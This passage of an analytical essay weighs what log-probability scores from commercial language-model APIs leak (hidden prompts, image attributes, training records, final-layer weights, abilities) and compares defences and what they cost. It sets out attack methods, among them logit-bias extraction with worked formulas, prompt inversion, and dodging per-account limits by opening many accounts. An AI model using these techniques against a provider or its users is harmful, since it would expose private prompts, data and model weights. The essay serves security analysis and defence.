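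4. The attacker did not already have the information.
5. No easier route leads to it.

Most experiments on leaks test whether the scores contain the information and whether someone can decode it. The other conditions depend on how a company deploys its model, especially on what its interface shows.

### What the main interfaces show in late 2026

Published accounts conflict on which commercial providers give access to log-probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major one to do so, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. A year later, Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show the top 20 log-probabilities.

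The 2025 statement left out Google, although Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, had announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform that July. But the 2026 statement is too broad for newer Gemini models. In the Google developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that these two models returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. An unidentified respondent replied that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them.

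Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends on the model. Its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens and a logit bias between −100 and 100, but notes that support varies. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the log-probability settings unless they switch off reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't let developers switch off reasoning, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they can presumably still return them for up to 20 tokens. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

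One possible motive is to protect the reasoning that a company hides. The scores for an answer depend on all the text before it, including this reasoning, so an inverter might recover some of it.

Anthropic exposes the fewest auxiliary outputs. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets customers use Claude models with OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias, and always returns an empty log-probabilities field.

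Customers who want scores from a closed model are therefore mostly limited to older or cheaper models. Hosts of open models can show many more scores.

An attacker without scores can still send the same prompt many times and count the replies. If a token has probability $p$ and the attacker sends $N$ requests, the typical relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

Estimating a token's probability with an error of 10% takes about 10,000 requests if the probability is 1%, and about a million if it is one in 10,000.

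Anthropic's settings make this harder. Claude 4.7 and later models accept only a top-p of 0.99, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 99.5%, no other token ever appears, and repeated requests reveal nothing about the others. Reasoning adds another complication, because each reply follows a different chain of reasoning and the counts average over all of them.

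Fedzechkina and colleagues argue that repeated sampling can recover the leaked information, but their probes used exact scores. When a model is confident about a yes-or-no question, sampling would recover very little of the information in those scores.

### Each kind of leak against the five conditions

| Leak | Access to scores | Information in them | Way to decode it | New to the attacker? | Easier route |
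|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image attributes | Up to 20 from some closed models, more from some hosts of open ones | Strong for the object in question, weak for the background if only 20 scores are visible | A probe trained on 100 to 5,000 queries | Not if the attacker supplied the image | Asking about the image, if the service allows it |
| Hidden prompts | Rare, because the best method needs thousands of scores per step | Strong | An inverter trained on the same model | Yes | The text of replies, or a request to repeat the prompt |
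| Training records | Rare, because the attacker needs scores for the record's own tokens | Weak for pretraining, stronger for fine-tuning | Comparison with other models | Usually | None established |
| Weights | Harder since 2024 | Strong, but only for the last layer | Standard linear algebra | Yes, for closed models | None known for this layer |
| Abilities | Unnecessary | Strong | Training a student | Yes | The text of ordinary replies |

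No leak clearly meets all five conditions on the main closed services. The risk is greater for a small company that runs an open model with its own secret prompt or private fine-tuning data and lets customers request as many scores as they like. An attacker can download the original model and use it to train a decoder without sending the company any requests.

The danger depends on what an attacker wants to recover. PILS recovers many ordinary prompts exactly but only part of the wording of a system message, and the model's replies alone often reveal what the message is about. For fine-tuning data, the model's scores may be the best evidence an attacker can get.

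To test whether a record was in the training data, an attacker usually needs the probability of each token in that record. OpenAI once provided these probabilities through a setting called "echo", which returned them with the customer's own text. Carlini and colleagues report that the company stopped returning probabilities for echoed text in 2023. An attacker can still submit the text before each token and check whether that token is among the 20 whose probabilities are visible. This takes one request per token and misses the unlikely tokens, which some membership attacks rely on most.

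The last layer of a closed model is new information for an attacker, but it has little immediate use. Carlini and colleagues suggest that it could improve other attacks, or that changes in it could reveal how a company's fine-tuning service works. They also describe a possible way to remove the unknown matrix $G$. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Only one of the infinitely many last layers that fit the outputs should have weights that all take these values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

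### When the observer does not own the input

A user who uploads a photograph and asks whether it shows a bicycle can already see the person standing beside it, so they learn almost nothing new from the scores. The warning from Fedzechkina and colleagues that uploaded images could leak sensitive attributes therefore applies only when someone else sees the scores without the image.

For example, suppose a company deletes its customers' photographs for privacy but keeps the model's answers and scores. An employee could send their own photographs to the same model with the same kind of question, train a probe on the results and apply it to the stored scores. The employee can't ask the model new questions about a deleted photograph, so there may be no easier way to learn what it showed.

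How much the scores reveal depends on how many the company kept. In the Apple study, several hundred were enough to detect an unmentioned person reliably, while the top 20 revealed little except some attributes of the object in question. A company that deletes photographs for privacy should therefore delete the scores too and keep only the answers.

A service might also let strangers ask one fixed question about a picture they can't see. For example, a property website could report whether a private photograph shows a parking space, along with the model's confidence. A stranger might learn about other things in the picture if the service returned many scores, and could ask directly whether there was a person in it if the service allowed any question.

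The most dangerous case is a smile detector that runs on a user's phone and sends its score to the company that trained it. The company can train the detector to encode a private attribute in that score. Limiting the number of scores doesn't prevent this, because the company controls the model.

### Copying a model's abilities

Competitors can copy a model without a leak by training a student model on the text of its replies. OpenAI even offers this technique, called distillation, as a service and lets customers store outputs to use in it.

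The top 20 scores make each reply more informative to a student model than text alone, because they also cover 19 alternatives to each token the teacher chose. In Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, training on a teacher's soft outputs recovered most of the accuracy lost by using only 3% of the data. An attacker without access to scores can partly compensate by paying for more replies.

Scores are also harder to use when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens, because many of the teacher's scores are for tokens the student doesn't have. Any student can still learn from the teacher's text, so hiding scores makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

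Withholding a model's reasoning may protect an ability better, since the reasoning can show how the model reached its answer. Anthropic omits the reasoning from replies sent through its compatibility interface, though its native interface can return a summary. A competitor is also unlikely to gain much from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on unrelated text it produced, because traits usually transfer only weakly between models with different origins.

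Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting the last layer threatens developers more than distillation already does. Distillation is surely more useful to most competitors, because it gives them a working model.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all scores | Direct reading of scores | Searches with logit bias, and inference from text | Customers and auditors lose the scores |
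| Show fewer scores | The strongest prompt inversion, and much of the image leak | Attributes of the object in question | Customers see fewer alternatives |
| Remove logit bias | Known ways to recover the complete list | Whatever the visible scores reveal | Customers can't favour or ban tokens |
| Keep biases from affecting returned scores | The cheapest extraction | Slower extraction from token choices | Customers can't see the biased probabilities |
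| Round scores or add noise | Precise extraction, if the distortion is large enough | Large differences between scores | Less accurate scores |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | Extraction through one account | Attackers with many accounts | Extensive record-keeping |
| Remove the low-rank limit | Extraction through the output subspace | Leaks about images and prompts | A new or much larger model |

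Showing fewer scores does little if a customer can still change them. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example, an interface that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely. If the top token's probability rises from $p$ to $p'$, the other token's original probability was

$$p_t = \frac{1 - p/p'}{1 - 1/e}$$

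For instance, a rise from 0.500 to 0.534 means the other token had a probability of about 0.1. The attacker needs only one more request per token. The estimates were accurate to about 6 bits, compared with 23 for the best method that used five scores. A very unlikely token barely changes the top token's probability, so rounding can easily hide the change.

Hiding the scores entirely slows the attacker down, since the best method without scores took about 15 times as many requests per logit as the best method with five visible scores. Finlayson and colleagues point out that this protection weakens over time, because once one person works out the output subspace and publishes it, everyone else needs fewer requests to get complete outputs. Chen and Gong showed that the chosen tokens can also reveal the absolute level of the logits.

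Removing logit bias is more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover complete outputs without logit bias. But customers use it to block unwanted words, keep replies in a required format or imitate fine-tuning. Letting customers submit a list of banned tokens instead would preserve some of these uses.

Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased requests for any one prompt. If each request reveals five scores, protecting a hidden state of 4,096 numbers requires a limit of about 800 requests. A company can't base the limit on the model's size, because anyone who found the limit would learn the size. It would also have to combine the records of all its customers, since an attacker can open many accounts, and this would create a privacy risk. Google has used a simpler limit. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*,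 a developer reported reaching a daily maximum after three requests with log-probabilities.

Noise large enough to hide the signal also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. If the system draws new noise for every request, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the noise away. A hundred repetitions reduce a typical error of 0.1 to 0.01. Using the same noise each time a prompt is repeated prevents this, and so does rounding. But a large difference between two scores can remain after either measure, and may be enough to reveal the colour of an object or the subject of a prompt.

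Changing the architecture takes more resources than any other defence. Carlini and colleagues describe a final stage made of two layers with a non-linear step between them, where the output of the first layer is wider than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary final layer with 4,096 hidden numbers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest other designs, including models that write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, fewer than the hidden numbers in a typical model, so the scores are no longer confined to a small part of the output space.

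Neither design would stop leaks of information about images or prompts, because the scores would still depend on a hidden state that contains that information. Both designs would also remove the subspace signature that auditors could use to identify the model.

### What secrecy costs auditors

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should treat the leak as a feature, because customers who can check for changes have more reason to trust a provider, and outsiders can audit a model without seeing its weights. Knowing the size of the hidden state doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. They acknowledged that complete outputs make model theft and prompt recovery more efficient, but considered the added harm small because both threats were already known.

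Their last point is the weakest, because an attack can be well known and still too expensive to use, and their own method made complete outputs much cheaper to collect. The following year, Finlayson co-wrote the PILS paper, which used this structure to recover more prompts.

The companies' reasons for secrecy are plausible too. Finlayson and colleagues note that complete lists are large and expensive to send, and that hiding them may prevent abuse and distillation. Carlini and colleagues recount that OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details of GPT-4.

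These reasons are strong for complete lists of scores but much weaker for 20 scores. Signature checks need more scores than the model has hidden numbers, and a list that long also exposes prompts and the last layer. Tracking changes takes only the leading scores for a single token. A company could therefore show 20 scores, keep biases from affecting them, and let customers detect changes inexpensively with little risk to its weights.

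The newest closed models offer less than this. Some of their restrictions also disable the method that uses near-ties between two tokens, rather than scores, to detect changes. That method works best at a temperature close to zero, but Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on.

OpenAI also used to offer a more direct signal, a "system fingerprint" that identified the configuration behind each reply and helped customers notice changes. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated, and Anthropic always leaves the field empty in its OpenAI-compatible interface. For these models, customers have to test the text of the replies, which costs more and misses small changes.

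Anthropic mentions a watermark in Claude's text. A watermark could help show where a text came from, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company had changed the model.

Companies could instead give complete scores only to a trusted auditor, like the third party that Finlayson and colleagues propose for disputes over harmful replies. But scores from real conversations contain information about users' prompts, so the auditor would need permission to handle private conversations. Auditors who use only their own prompts avoid this problem, but a dishonest provider might recognise those prompts.
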